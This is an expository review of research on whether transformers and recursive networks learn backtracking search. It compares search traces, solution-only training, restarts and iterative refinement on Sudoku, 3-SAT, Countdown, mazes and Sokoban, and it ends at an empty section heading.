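Two searches can reach the same partial solution by different routes. Both should then make the same decision about whether to continue or go back, because the same continuations are open to them. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked whether transformers learn to decide on this basis. They define a state to include the alternatives that the search has already tried, so a model that sees only the current state has all the information it needs.

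In their experiments, outside software carries out rule propagation, reports any contradiction this exposes, writes the resulting state into the trace, and returns to an earlier choice. The model chooses variables and values, and signals when to go back. Without the software, every model they tested solved almost nothing.

They found two separate problems. The first, which they call scattered retrieval, appears when the facts that the model needs are spread across the trace. They demonstrated it on trees in which one root has k children. The model visits the children one at a time and must recognise when it has seen them all. If it retrieves each fact correctly with probability r, and the errors are independent, it gets everything right with probability

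rᵏ

With r = 0.99, that is 96% for four children but only 53% for 64. The measured accuracy followed this curve closely, except at k = 128. The remedy, which Phua and colleagues call localization, is to list the visited children at every return to the root. The curve seems to describe slow learning more than a fixed limit, since models trained on the plain format also reached at least 99.9% accuracy at k = 64 once their training converged. They needed about 20 passes through the data, versus fewer than 10 for the localized format, whose traces were 16 times as long.

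The second problem, history entanglement, persists even when the trace explicitly includes everything the model needs. The trace also shows how the search reached the current state, and during training that route often correlates with the right action, so the model learns to rely on it. Phua and colleagues tested this by presenting the same state after two different histories. On 28,420 such pairs from satisfiability problems with three terms per clause (3-SAT), an ordinary transformer chose the same action only 71% of the time. On a smaller set from graph colouring, in which linked nodes must have different colours, it did so 89% of the time.

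Their fix is a mask on the model's attention. Each decision step can read the problem statement and its own state, but none of the earlier steps. If the model also counts positions afresh at each step, its output cannot depend on the history. The masked model accordingly agreed with itself on every pair, which confirms that the mask does its job but follows from the design. How many problems it solves is a more informative test:

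| Task | Solved with the mask | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, 50 variables, full history in the input | 28.9% | 16.5% |
| 3-SAT, 50 variables, only the current state | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| Graph colouring, 30 nodes | 98.3% | 69.9% |
| Graph colouring, 50 nodes | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| Blocks World, 5 blocks | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| Blocks World, 7 blocks | 16.1% | 5.2% |

Token limits differ between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are fair. In a fourth domain, parsing ambiguous expressions, the masked model succeeded every time with or without the history, while the ordinary model did much worse without it.

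The masked model is designed so that it can't read the history, yet in the first two rows it solves three times as many problems when the history is absent. Phua and colleagues attribute this to the length of the input, which pushes later steps into positions that didn't occur in training. The token limit probably contributes too. With the full history, nearly all the masked model's failures were timeouts, and its runs typically made about 30 decisions, compared with about 95 for a small network that received only the current state.

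The mask was the only one of their remedies for models trained on full traces that worked. Randomly dropping earlier steps did not help, and neither did keeping only the last three or adding a training penalty for answers that changed with the history. But an ordinary transformer trained on 100,000 separate states, with no history at all, solved 93.0% of the 3-SAT problems. What matters, then, is that the model learns from states in isolation, and a mask is one way to arrange that. (None of these problems is hard for conventional software. Simple hand-written rules solved all of them, and the authors present the experiments as a diagnosis rather than as a better solver.)

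The masked model depends less on the history than the ordinary model does, but it isn't always better at detecting when to backtrack. One measure is how often a model rates a state with an exposed contradiction as more in need of backtracking than a state without one. On 3-SAT, the ordinary model scored 0.94 with the history and 0.77 without it, while the masked model scored 0.90 in both cases. At a probability cut-off of 0.5, the masked model missed about half of the exposed contradictions and wrongly flagged 9% of the viable states for backtracking.

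In this setting, wrongly abandoning a viable state does far more harm than missing a dead end, because the search never returns to a good branch it has left, whereas a missed dead end only wastes time until the software exposes a contradiction. If a solution path contains M checks and each wrongly rejects it with probability α, the path survives with probability (1 − α)ᴹ. Phua and colleagues tested both kinds of error by adding them to a perfect judge. Missing half of the dead ends left the success rate at 100%, but rejecting 10% of viable states lowered it to 89%, and rejecting 30% lowered it to 17%. The last two rates are higher than the formula predicts for a single path because most problems had several solution paths. In the Sudoku model of Giannoulis and colleagues, nothing else catches a contradiction that the model overlooks, so the error can end up in its answer.

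It is unclear how much history entanglement affects that Sudoku model. Its transcripts leave it open to the problem, and the mask would not help, because the model never restates the board and so has to read its earlier moves. When Phua and colleagues removed the details of each variable from their state descriptions, the masked model solved fewer than 5% of problems. But their models had about 6 million parameters and were trained on 5,000 traces, while the Sudoku model had 42 million parameters and was trained on roughly 96 million puzzles. With that much training, a model may learn to ignore void entries without a mask, and the Sudoku model's 99% accuracy suggests that it mostly does.

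### Dead ends that no contradiction has exposed

All of these results concern what Phua and colleagues call reactive detection, in which the model goes back after propagation has exposed a contradiction. In proactive detection, the model would recognise a dead end while every rule still appears satisfied. Consider these clauses:

(a or b or c), (a or b or not c), (a or not b or c), (a or not b or not c)

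If a solver sets a = false, each clause still has two open terms. Propagation forces no assignments and no clause fails, but no values of b and c can satisfy all four clauses. A reactive solver returns to a only after trying both values of b and reaching a contradiction each time, while a proactive one would return immediately.

The model also learns reactive detection from the Sudoku transcripts, since the program writes d only when it reaches a conflict. But the Sudoku model must find the conflict without help from software.

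With perfect proactive detection, a solver would notice each wrong choice immediately, so search would be almost trivial. But perfect detection is as hard as the original problem, because it requires deciding whether a partial assignment can be extended to a solution. Limited detection still helps. Phua and colleagues' masked model solved 31% of the 3-SAT problems when it backtracked only on exposed contradictions, and 79% when a conventional solver looked ahead from each choice, stopping after at most 50 conflicts.

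Their attempts to train a network for this role failed. Two classifiers trained on correctly labelled states never intervened at their default settings. When adjusted to intervene more readily, they removed good branches and the success rate fell. One likely reason is that the training traces rarely contained the kind of state the model reached in its own searches. Training on those states addressed the mismatch, but performance drifted and collapsed within a few rounds.

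## Do models that write out their search solve more problems?

Models that write out their search can't predict most dead ends, but they still solve more problems than models that don't in most published comparisons that allow one attempt per problem. The results are more mixed when the other models can use the same amount of computation to make repeated attempts, because starting again is also a way to recover from a mistake.

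### Sudoku with and without guesses

Giannoulis and colleagues compared their backtracking model with two of the solvers they criticise, the Recurrent Relational Network (RRN) and the Recurrent Transformer. Both had been trained on the RRN dataset, whose puzzles have 17 to 34 clues. A solver can do badly because the test puzzles differ from its training puzzles, so the researchers also retrained both networks on their own random puzzles. The table gives the percentage of boards solved.

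| Solver | Trained on | Random puzzles | Puzzles that need no guess | RRN puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Relational Network | RRN | 79.3 | 90.7 | 98.9 |
| Recurrent Relational Network | random | 92.4 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| Recurrent Transformer | RRN | 82.2 | 93.9 | 99.5 |
| Recurrent Transformer | random | 92.6 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Backtracking model | random | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

Retraining closed more than half of the gap on random puzzles, leaving about six points. There is no gap on the RRN puzzles.

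The fourth column covers 1.9 million puzzles, from a public collection of 3 million, that the seven human strategies of Shah and colleagues can finish without a guess. On these, the retrained Recurrent Transformer is only 0.2 points behind the backtracking model. On the whole collection it scores 92.5% and the backtracking model 98.9%, so nearly all of the difference must come from the other 1.1 million puzzles. Subtraction gives about 81% for the Recurrent Transformer on those puzzles, 82% for the Recurrent Relational Network and 98% for the backtracking model. An ability to guess and retreat should matter on these puzzles, so this gap is better evidence for the error-recovery claim than the headline figure.

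The comparison is still between whole systems, which differ in architecture and loss as well as in the use of search. Training the same transformer on the same puzzles to predict the whole grid at once would have isolated the effect of the trace, but Giannoulis and colleagues did not do this. They also do not compare how much computation the solvers use on each puzzle.

The paper's second test is weaker evidence of error recovery. The model solved 99.1% of problems in 1-in-3 SAT, a version of satisfiability in which exactly one of the three terms in each clause must be true. The problems had 25 variables and 15 clauses. Each clause accepts three of the eight settings of its variables, so a random formula of this size has about 2²⁵ × (3/8)¹⁵ ≈ 14 solutions on average, and a solver can often find one without backtracking. The paper doesn't report how competing methods scored on this task.

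### Clean deductions in a good order

Shah and colleagues provide a closer match, since Giannoulis and colleagues copied their architecture. The success of their solution-only model depended heavily on the order of the entries in its training data:

| Order of cells in training | Cells correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.64% | 7.2% |
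| Order in which a solver filled them | 94.23% | 87.18% |

All three models trained on correct digits, but only the solver-order model could learn to fill the easy cells first. To find out what the others lacked, Shah and colleagues gave the models hints during the test about which cell the solver would fill next. The hints raised the random-order model's cell accuracy by only about three points, to 54.57%. Having trained on cells of every difficulty at once, it had not learned to fill even the easy ones. The solver-order model reached 99.02% with hints, so it could usually fill a given cell correctly, and most of its errors without hints came from choosing the wrong cell.

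Beam search recovered much of this loss. The decoding program keeps the k most probable partial solutions, extends each by a token, and again keeps the best k. With k = 5, the model solved 94.21% of the puzzles. This is a limited form of error recovery that happens outside the text, because the program can drop a partial solution that becomes improbable. It relies on the model's own probabilities and needs no verifier, but Shah and colleagues estimate that it increases computation by a factor of k².

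The conclusion that a transformer can learn a complex reasoning task without seeing an entire search trace is right for puzzles that need no guess. But the backtracking model scores 99.5% on these puzzles with only two of the seven strategies. Guessing apparently makes up for the missing strategies, although the backtracking model also trained on about fifty times as many puzzles.

Giannoulis and colleagues report that the solver-order model solves 67.16% of the full collection of 3 million puzzles, far below the 98.9% for their own model. That is still higher than one might expect, because puzzles within reach of the seven strategies can account for only about 55 of the 67 points. If the figures are comparable, the model also solved about a third of the puzzles that the program it learned from failed to solve, even though it could not retract a wrong entry.

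### Messy searches as training data

The comparisons on Countdown and planning problems are better controlled, because the search-trace model and the solution-only model have the same architecture and use the same problems. Gandhi and colleagues trained two transformers of 250 million parameters on 500,000 Countdown problems for the same number of steps. One was trained on a correct solution path for every problem, and the other on search traces, only 57% of which reached a solution. The search-trace model solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the solution-only model.

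The model trained on search traces solved twice as many problems as the solution-only model, even though it saw fewer correct solutions. However, a problem counts as solved if the correct path appears anywhere in the output. A search trace of up to 4,096 tokens can try many paths, whereas the solution-only model writes one path of a few lines. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to search usefully in text, but not that this is the best use of 4,096 tokens.

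Lehnert and colleagues trained models of 15, 46 and 175 million parameters on maze datasets of different sizes to test how much data and how large a model each format needs. The search-trace models found shortest paths more often than larger solution-only models that had seen ten times as many examples. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the solution-only models did much worse, while the search-trace models got only a little worse by comparison. The gap also widened on larger mazes.

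One of these results is evidence against the argument that errors must compound. In a version where each maze had a single correct trace, the best models reproduced the whole trace, often thousands of tokens long, for more than 90% of the test mazes. To get through 2,000 tokens without a mistake 90% of the time, a model can make at most about one error in 19,000 tokens. Models can therefore produce long outputs accurately when each token follows from the text before it.

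In the version with several correct traces, each model produced 64 outputs per maze, and Lehnert and colleagues counted a success if any of them contained a shortest path. Even with 64 attempts, the solution-only models solved fewer mazes than the models that wrote out their search. But the search traces were 10 to 100 times longer than the plain solutions, so equal computation would have given the solution-only models at least 640 attempts per maze, and nobody knows how many mazes they would have solved.

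The advantage was smaller on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. These are the results on 200 test puzzles:

| Model | Parameters | Solved | Solved with a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search-trace | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Search-trace, after three rounds of shortening | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
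| Solution-only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Search-trace | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solution-only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

At 175 million parameters, the solution-only model solves as many puzzles as the search-trace model, and the remaining difference is in how often the plan is the shortest. This makes sense, because a solver can stumble on a workable plan but has to rule out shorter ones to be sure that a plan is the shortest, and A\* does exactly that. (Many of the standard errors are around one point, so the gap of one point between the two largest models means little.)

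The shortening procedure trains the model on shorter traces that it wrote itself. The model writes 32 traces for each training puzzle, and the shortest one that ends in a shortest plan replaces the original trace if it is shorter. Much of the original search was evidently unnecessary, since after three rounds the model's traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of the A\* program it had first imitated, and it found shortest plans slightly more often.

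### The same computation spent on fresh attempts

Qin and colleagues asked whether one long search uses computation better than many short attempts. They trained small transformers from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku, some on traces of depth-first search and some on the correct path alone. At test time, the search-trace model could write up to 4,096 tokens, while the solution-only model used best-of-n sampling.

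They matched the two by the number of arithmetic operations. In a transformer, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so the cost of a sequence grows faster than its length. Their formula for T tokens is

cost = L × (A × T + d × T(T + 1)/2)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network and A is the fixed cost of a token in one layer. For the Countdown model of 17 million parameters, this makes a trace of 4,096 tokens as expensive as about eleven sequences of 512 tokens, although it is only eight times as long. Long traces thus pay a penalty that separate attempts avoid.

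At every level of computation, the solution-only model solved more problems on Countdown and the search-trace model solved more on Sudoku. In both games, the solution-only model gained roughly the same number of points each time its computation doubled, while the search-trace model's gains tapered off. The test sets had only 200 problems, which leaves a margin of about seven points either way on a score near 50%, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single gap.

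The Countdown result looks like a contradiction of Gandhi and colleagues, but the two studies agree where they overlap. With its full 4,096 tokens, Qin and colleagues' search-trace model solved 102 of 200 problems, or 51%, the same proportion as the much larger model of Gandhi and colleagues. The difference lies in what the solution-only model is allowed to do. Gandhi and colleagues gave it one attempt. If every problem were equally hard and each attempt succeeded with probability 0.257, three attempts would solve

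1 − (1 − 0.257)³ ≈ 59%

of the problems, which already beats the search trace. In reality some problems are much harder than others, so the curve rises more slowly, but a budget of 4,096 tokens pays for many more than three attempts.

The result also depends on having a verifier that can easily check every answer, so that one correct answer among 64 is enough. Qin and colleagues also tried majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no verifier. It did about as well as a single attempt, partly because many Countdown problems have several correct paths, which split the vote. The case for repeated attempts is therefore much weaker where answers are hard to check.

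### Why the search traces did worse on Countdown

Qin and colleagues offer two explanations for the search-trace model's weak results on Countdown. One is that the model copies the search of its teacher, a depth-first program, including the inefficient parts. They counted how many wrong endings each solver reached before it found a solution. The search-trace model tended to make many mistakes on the same problems where the program had. The solution-only model solved most of its problems within ten attempts, and the problems it could solve within a given number of mistakes overlapped much less with those the program could. Because it had seen only correct paths, it was free to learn which operations look promising.

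The count slightly favors the solution-only model, because each of its mistakes is a complete failed answer, while a search can reach a new wrong ending by changing only the last operation. But the results for different model sizes support the same conclusion. On Countdown, search-trace models of 3 to 144 million parameters all did about equally well, while solution-only models improved with size. The program that wrote the traces solved only 57% of problems, so a model that imitated it perfectly would solve no more than that. On Sudoku, where the program solved 97% of the test boards, search-trace models improved with size.

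If poor training traces are the problem, better ones should help. Qin and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of 32 search strategies, some depth-first and some breadth-first. It did better than the original search-trace model and came close to the limit set by its new training data, but it didn't outperform the solution-only model. None of the hand-written strategies they tried was clearly the best, which suggests that good search traces are hard to design.

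Their other explanation is that a model forced to write every step doesn't learn to do any of them internally. To test this, they removed one intermediate step from each trace, so the model had to look one operation ahead. This brought it roughly level with the solution-only model. They report that it solved every problem the original search-trace model had solved, plus others, but their table shows that it lost 19 of those problems and gained 41 that the original had missed, for a total of 124 against 102. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't prove that the model learned to do the missing step internally, because shorter traces also fit more of the search into the same budget.

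Both explanations attribute the problem to the training traces rather than to backtracking itself. Reinforcement learning is a good test of this because it rewards correct answers and no longer requires the model to imitate anything. Qin and colleagues continued training both Countdown models on the same problems with GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The search-trace model then solved nearly 70% of problems at full length, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from, and its mistakes became less like the program's. Its score was now about level with the solution-only model's score before reinforcement learning.

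After reinforcement learning, the solution-only model could solve 82 of the 200 test problems in a single attempt, more than any hand-written strategy solved with a similarly small budget. But it could already solve these problems within 64 attempts before training, and its answers were now so alike that further attempts added little. The experiment covered only Countdown, so it is unknown whether the same would happen on Sudoku.

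Gandhi and colleagues had earlier found smaller gains of the same kind, of five or six points, when they fine-tuned their search-trace model on its own successful traces and when they rewarded correct and short ones. The improved models solved about 36% of the training problems on which the original search had failed, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the twelve search programs could solve. A search-trace model can therefore learn to solve problems that the programs it imitates cannot, but it needs more than imitation to do so.

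### One guess, then start again

Giannoulis and colleagues' guess-and-restart method also does not imitate failed searches. It fails on 0.2% of random Sudokus, compared with 1.1% for the backtracking model.

Its training loss is the expected number of attempts. If P is the total probability of the backdoors (the guesses that work), the first success comes on attempt k with probability (1 − P)ᵏ⁻¹ × P, so the loss is

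P + 2(1 − P)P + 3(1 − P)²P + … = 1/P

By contrast, summed cross-entropy, the loss they used for the backtracking model, penalises the model for neglecting any one backdoor. Suppose a puzzle has two backdoors:

| Probabilities of the two backdoors | Expected attempts | Summed cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.001 | 1.11 | 7.01 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 1.67 | 2.41 |

Cross-entropy strongly prefers the second row, although it takes 50% more attempts. The two losses also push the network in different directions during training. When the model minimises log(1/P), the push on the score of each backdoor is proportional to

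pᵢ × (1 − P)/P

so the guesses that the model already favours grow fastest, and the push fades as P approaches 1. With summed cross-entropy and m backdoors, the push is 1 − m × pᵢ, which is negative for any backdoor above its equal share. The model then has to take probability away from a guess that works.

Giannoulis and colleagues compared the trained models with an imaginary player who knows the solution but not which cells are backdoors, so enters a correct digit in a random empty cell. This player needs a median of 2.3 guesses, barely more than the 2.2 needed by the model trained with summed cross-entropy. The model trained on expected attempts needs 1.5 and beats the player on more than 80% of puzzles, so it must have learned which cells are useful to fill as well as which digits are right.

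Restarting without a memory wastes some guesses, but the waste is limited. If b of m equally plausible guesses work, a solver with no memory needs m/b attempts on average, and one that never repeats a guess needs (m + 1)/(b + 1). With one good guess in ten, that is 10 against 5.5, and with three in ten it is 3.3 against 2.75. When some guesses are likelier than others, the cost can be higher. Giannoulis and colleagues prove that the best memoryless policy never needs more than

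1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

times as many attempts as the best ordered list of n guesses. Sudoku has 729 combinations of cell and digit, so the factor is at most about 7.2. Their proof gives each guess on the list a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being the first to work. The best list is itself hard to find. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a list less than four times as long, on average, as the best one.

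Backtracking and starting again are nearly the same on Sudoku at this depth, so we can't conclude that starting again is better. Every entry before the first guess follows from the rules, so a restart rebuilds the board on which the model made that guess. But after a failure, the backtracking model has to try another digit in the same cell, whereas the restarting model can choose any cell. If a guess is correct but doesn't finish the puzzle, the backtracking model makes a second guess on top of it, while the restarting model discards it and tries to find a first guess that does.

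Giannoulis and colleagues attribute the higher score to training on successful attempts only. That is plausible, but the restarting model also has its temporary draft of the whole board and gets as many attempts as it needs. They did not test either difference separately or compare the methods at equal computation.

### When does going back beat starting again?

Restarting beats backtracking in Giannoulis and colleagues' Sudoku experiments but loses to it in Qin and colleagues', even though the puzzles come from nearly identical distributions. The kind of restart probably explains much of the difference. Giannoulis and colleagues' model detects when the rules can't fill any more cells, and it samples randomly only for the guess itself. Qin and colleagues' solution-only model doesn't mark its guesses, so it samples every token randomly, even for cells that the rules determine. If this makes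 0.5% of entries wrong, about a quarter of boards with 60 blank cells will contain an error. Each new attempt then has to get all the easy cells right again as well as the hard one.

How much backtracking helps depends on how many choices must be right and how soon a mistake shows. Suppose a problem requires d choices in a row, each with two options, and the solver can only guess between them. A solver that starts over after every failure needs 2ᵈ attempts on average. If mistakes show immediately, a solver that goes back one step needs at most two tries per choice. For three choices, that is eight full attempts against at most six single steps, and for twenty choices, about a million against at most forty. But if a mistake shows only at the end, backtracking has to try half of the complete paths on average. Its advantage then shrinks to a factor of about two, which a model that is good at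 guessing the first choice can easily overcome.

Countdown with four numbers is close to the unfavourable case. A player makes only three choices and usually can't be sure that a path has failed until the last operation gives the wrong number. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 blank cells, and rule propagation often exposes a wrong guess well before the board is full.

Qin and colleagues attributed the difference to depth and tested this by changing both games. In their deeper Countdown, the player has eight numbers, must use the first four to reach the fifth, and then uses the fifth and the remaining three to reach the final target. The solution-only model's lead shrank sharply in this version and in some cases reversed. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, which reduced the search-trace model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the result at 17 million was unclear.

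However, the deeper Countdown also has a halfway target, which lets the player check whether the first half is right. Suppose a model solves each half with probability 0.3. A fresh attempt at the whole game succeeds 9% of the time, so it takes about eleven attempts, or up to 22 halves. A model that can keep a correct first half needs fewer than seven halves on average. The experiment therefore supports the view that going back helps when there is correct work to keep, but it can't separate the effect of a deeper search from the effect of finding mistakes earlier.

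Starting again also has a limit that doesn't show up in Sudoku. If a problem needed five good guesses instead of one, and the model found each with probability 0.5, only one attempt in 32 would succeed. Giannoulis and colleagues suggest extending their method to several levels, so that the model can return to any earlier guess, even before reaching a dead end. They have not yet worked out how to train such a model.

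## Can a model correct itself without writing out its search?

The Sudoku solvers that Giannoulis and colleagues criticise for predicting the whole grid at once do revise their answers before outputting them. The revisions happen inside the network, in repeated rounds of calculation, so there is no written record of them.

### Messages between cells

The best-documented case is the Recurrent Relational Network. Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017), in *Recurrent Relational Networks*, link each of the 81 cells to the 20 others in its row, column or box. Every cell j has a hidden state hⱼ, a list of numbers that starts from the cell's clue (if it has one) and its position. In each round, every cell sends a message to its neighbours, adds up the messages it receives and updates its state:

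mⱼ = Σ f(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over the neighbours i of cell j

new hⱼ = g(hⱼ, xⱼ, mⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the cell's original content, and f and g are small learned networks reused in every round. A third learned network turns each state into nine probabilities, one per digit. Every round therefore produces a full draft of the grid, and an observer can watch it change. The training loss covers all the drafts. When Palm and colleagues applied it only to the last draft, the network was harder to train and performed worse.

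The network solved 94.1% of 17-clue puzzles after 32 rounds, the number used in training. The same network solved 96.6% after 64 rounds, so the extra rounds turned some wrong grids into right ones. A version with a single round solved none.

Palm and colleagues use the phrase "single forward pass" only for plain networks, in contrast to their own. Their network avoids some of the limits of a one-shot predictor. Its rounds share weights, so a user can run more of them and the amount of computation isn't fixed. Each round builds on the states that produced the previous draft, although it doesn't read the draft's digits. The Recurrent Transformer of 2023 works similarly but uses attention instead of messages. Xu and colleagues count recurrent transformers among the methods that partly avoid a fixed computation budget, since the number of iterations can grow with the difficulty of the problem.

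When a draft improves with more rounds, the model may be correcting a mistake or just finishing an incomplete answer. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), one network settles gradually over as many as 1,500 sweeps. It took longer to solve boards that required longer chains of dependent deductions, with a correlation of 0.85. That looks more like a series of deductions than a search with backtracking. A smaller recursive version solved 80% of the boards at the first of its 32 stages, and only hard boards benefited from later stages.

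### Rewriting the whole grid

Newer recursive models feed their draft answer back into the network. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which holds the puzzle x, a draft answer y and a working state z. In each cycle, it updates z six times, using x, y and z, and then updates y once, using y and z. Three cycles make one improvement step, which can replace any digit in the draft, and the model takes up to 16 steps. With seven updates per cycle and two layers in the network, an answer can go through up to 16 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 672 layers of computation.

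After training on 1,000 puzzles, this model solved 87.4% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of difficult Sudokus. Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, solved 55.0%. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists later related models that reach 97% and 99.9%. None of these models writes out a search.

The limit of 16 steps cuts off many computations that would have succeeded. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running two trained versions for 512 steps on 1,000 very hard Sudokus from a players' forum. One version's score rose from 59.2% to 87.5% and the other's from 74.4% to 91.9%. In the first version, the puzzles solved late took a median of 62 steps. Once this version found a solution, it kept it in 859 of the 875 solved puzzles and recovered it by the end in the other 16. Its internal state moved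 much less after the solution appeared, but kept moving on unsolved puzzles. A user might therefore be able to tell a finished computation from an unfinished one without checking the grid.

Researchers disagree about what happens between the input and the final answer. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) decodes its model's intermediate Sudoku grids and finds that they resemble a depth-first search that backtracks at dead ends. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, conclude that the same model seems to guess. Its answer becomes correct suddenly at one critical step instead of improving steadily, and the model can settle into more than one final state. It can also fail on a puzzle with only one blank cell, which would be strange if it had learned to search.

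Krishna and colleagues found a similar jump in the Tiny Recursive Model. For 99.3% of the puzzles solved late, the part of the state that holds the answer changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step.

Decoded grids alone can't settle this question. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) treats them as "observational sanity checks rather than causal evidence". But they do show that some of these models work very differently from a depth-first program. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) prints the successive drafts of another looped network on a puzzle with 23 clues. The first draft has 31 correct cells, so only eight of the 58 blanks are right, barely more than random digits would give. Its top row contains six 8s. Later drafts have 53, 60, 74 and finally 81 correct cells. A depth-first solver would never fill a row with six 8s, because it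 abandons a branch at the first conflict, but this network fills in the whole grid, gets most of the blanks wrong, and then repairs them.

### When filled cells stay fixed

Masked diffusion models also solve a grid in several steps, but the plain version cannot correct a cell it has already filled in. All the blanks start out masked. At each step, the network predicts the masked cells and fills in some of them, and the next step takes these as input. The model can determine the order and fill in easy cells first. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) explains that a token stays fixed once the model has decoded it, even if it is wrong.

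*Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a plain model with one that learns to leave difficult cells until later. The second model solved 287 puzzles that the plain one failed in all three training runs. In 45.6% of these, the plain model had committed too early to a cell that simple rules could not determine, or could determine only after many rounds. Filling cells in a better order avoids such mistakes, but the model still cannot undo one.

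Other variants add a way to revise tokens the model has already written. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, train an existing model to score the quality of each token it has written. The model can then mask low-scoring tokens and predict them again, without a verifier. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) instead gives the model a second mode, in which it can directly change any token in a complete answer. The model learns this mode from its own outputs, including their errors, so it gets practice correcting mistakes, which solution-only training does not provide.

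### A search that starts too late

A solver can also have a full set of backtracking tools and get almost no use from them. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) presents a network that keeps a list of possible digits for every cell and crosses out unlikely candidates on each pass. The solver treats a cell with no candidates as a dead end and guesses when several remain. It reaches 99.9% on Sudoku-Extreme.

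In *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, Komissarov (2026) rebuilt this solver and added depth-first search, learned guesses and a shared list of rejected grids. An exact checker ensures that the system outputs only correct solutions. On 6 × 6 Sudokus with 20 clues, the first pass left exactly one candidate in every blank cell of all 180 test puzzles, so the system had nothing left to search.

On a harder set with 14 clues, the system solved 137 of 180 puzzles. In all 43 failures, and in none of the successes, the first pass had crossed out a digit that the solution needed. Komissarov calls this first-pass poisoning. It guarantees failure because the solver never restores a crossed-out candidate, and restarting doesn't help because the network always makes the same deletions when given the same clues. No puzzle with a clean first pass failed later, which is the more informative result because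 the design doesn't guarantee it.

The extra search didn't change which puzzles the system solved, but it cut the number of wrong grids the checker had to reject from 74,864 to 50. A more cautious threshold for crossing out candidates had no effect, because the network was highly confident even in its wrong deletions.

Komissarov tested the diagnosis by renaming the digits throughout a Sudoku, which leaves the puzzle the same but may change the network's mistakes. Running each pass on four renamed copies, and keeping every candidate that survived in at least one, raised the score to 180 out of 180. Four or eight runs on identical copies fixed none of the 43 poisoned first passes. Renaming digits during training also raised accuracy on 9 × 9 puzzles with 25 clues from below 1% to 96.5%.

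The first pass rules out so many candidates because the network is trained to cross out every one that appears in no known solution. When there is only one solution, a network that learns this perfectly gives the whole answer in one pass.

Colouring a graph from scratch is different because no colour can be ruled out at any node at the start. Swapping two colours throughout a valid solution gives another valid solution. On such problems, with three colours, 40 nodes and few links, the first pass settled only 1.4% of the nodes. Depth-first search now solved more problems than restarting did, but only by 2.9 points on average over three training runs. The network was also poor at the task, while an ordinary backtracking program solved these problems in about a millisecond.

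One reason for caution is that AI agents carried out the experiments and drafted the paper, under Komissarov's direction and review. Another is that the 6 × 6 test grids are all transformed versions of training grids, because so few distinct ones exist. The rebuilt solver also left out the digit renaming that the original method uses, so the original may not have the same fault.

The main qualification is that one forward pass can include repeated computation. The original network runs its layers 16 times within each pass, and its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme falls from 99.9% to 48% when it runs them only once. Komissarov's version also repeats its layers within a pass, so what he calls a one-shot predictor may revise its draft internally, much as the Recurrent Relational Network does. His result shows that the outer loop of guessing and backtracking goes unused on these puzzles, but it doesn't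 establish what happens inside a pass.

### Networks that work with a classical solver

If a network's first answer is usually right, a conventional program can handle the recovery. In *G-RRM* (Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues, 2026), a recursive model proposes a full Sudoku grid, and its scores determine which values a classical solver tries first. The solver can still try every alternative, so a bad proposal slows the solver down but can't prevent a solution. The network's grid was correct for 91.1% of the 9 × 9 puzzles. The table compares the median times of a simple backtracking program and two modern SAT solvers, Glucose and CaDiCaL.

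| Solver | Time alone | Time with hints | Speed-up if all hints are right | Speed-up if some are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 20.5 ms | 0.62 ms | 30.1× | 0.98× |
| Glucose | 0.35 ms | 0.21 ms | 1.67× | 1.00× |
| CaDiCaL | 5.52 ms | 5.41 ms | 1.03× | 1.03× |

Over all puzzles, the median speed-up was 33.3× for backtracking and 1.70× for Glucose, while CaDiCaL did not speed up significantly. Bertram and colleagues conclude that hints help only if search takes up most of the solver's time and the solver can overrule the hints. The first condition is well supported, because CaDiCaL spends most of its time on overhead that better guesses can't reduce.

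The second is less convincing. Glucose can overrule the hints more easily than CaDiCaL, but neither solver gained significantly at any grid size when some of the hints were wrong. In those cases, the hints mostly favor a wrong direction with high confidence, and at worst they almost tripled the number of dead ends for the backtracking program. The practical value is also uncertain because the times exclude running the network, which would have to take under 0.15 milliseconds per puzzle for Glucose to save time overall.

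Xu and colleagues reverse the roles, using a program to clear some of the cells and a network to refill them. They compared several rules for choosing what to clear, such as the cells involved in the most violations or those where the network's two best values were nearly tied. Choosing with some randomness worked better than always taking the top-ranked cells. For refilling, the most likely value worked better than a random draw. Randomness in clearing may help because, if both choices are deterministic, the solver can clear the same cells and restore the same mistakes repeatedly. Komissarov's renamed digits have an effect similar to random clearing.

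### Answers that change in hidden steps

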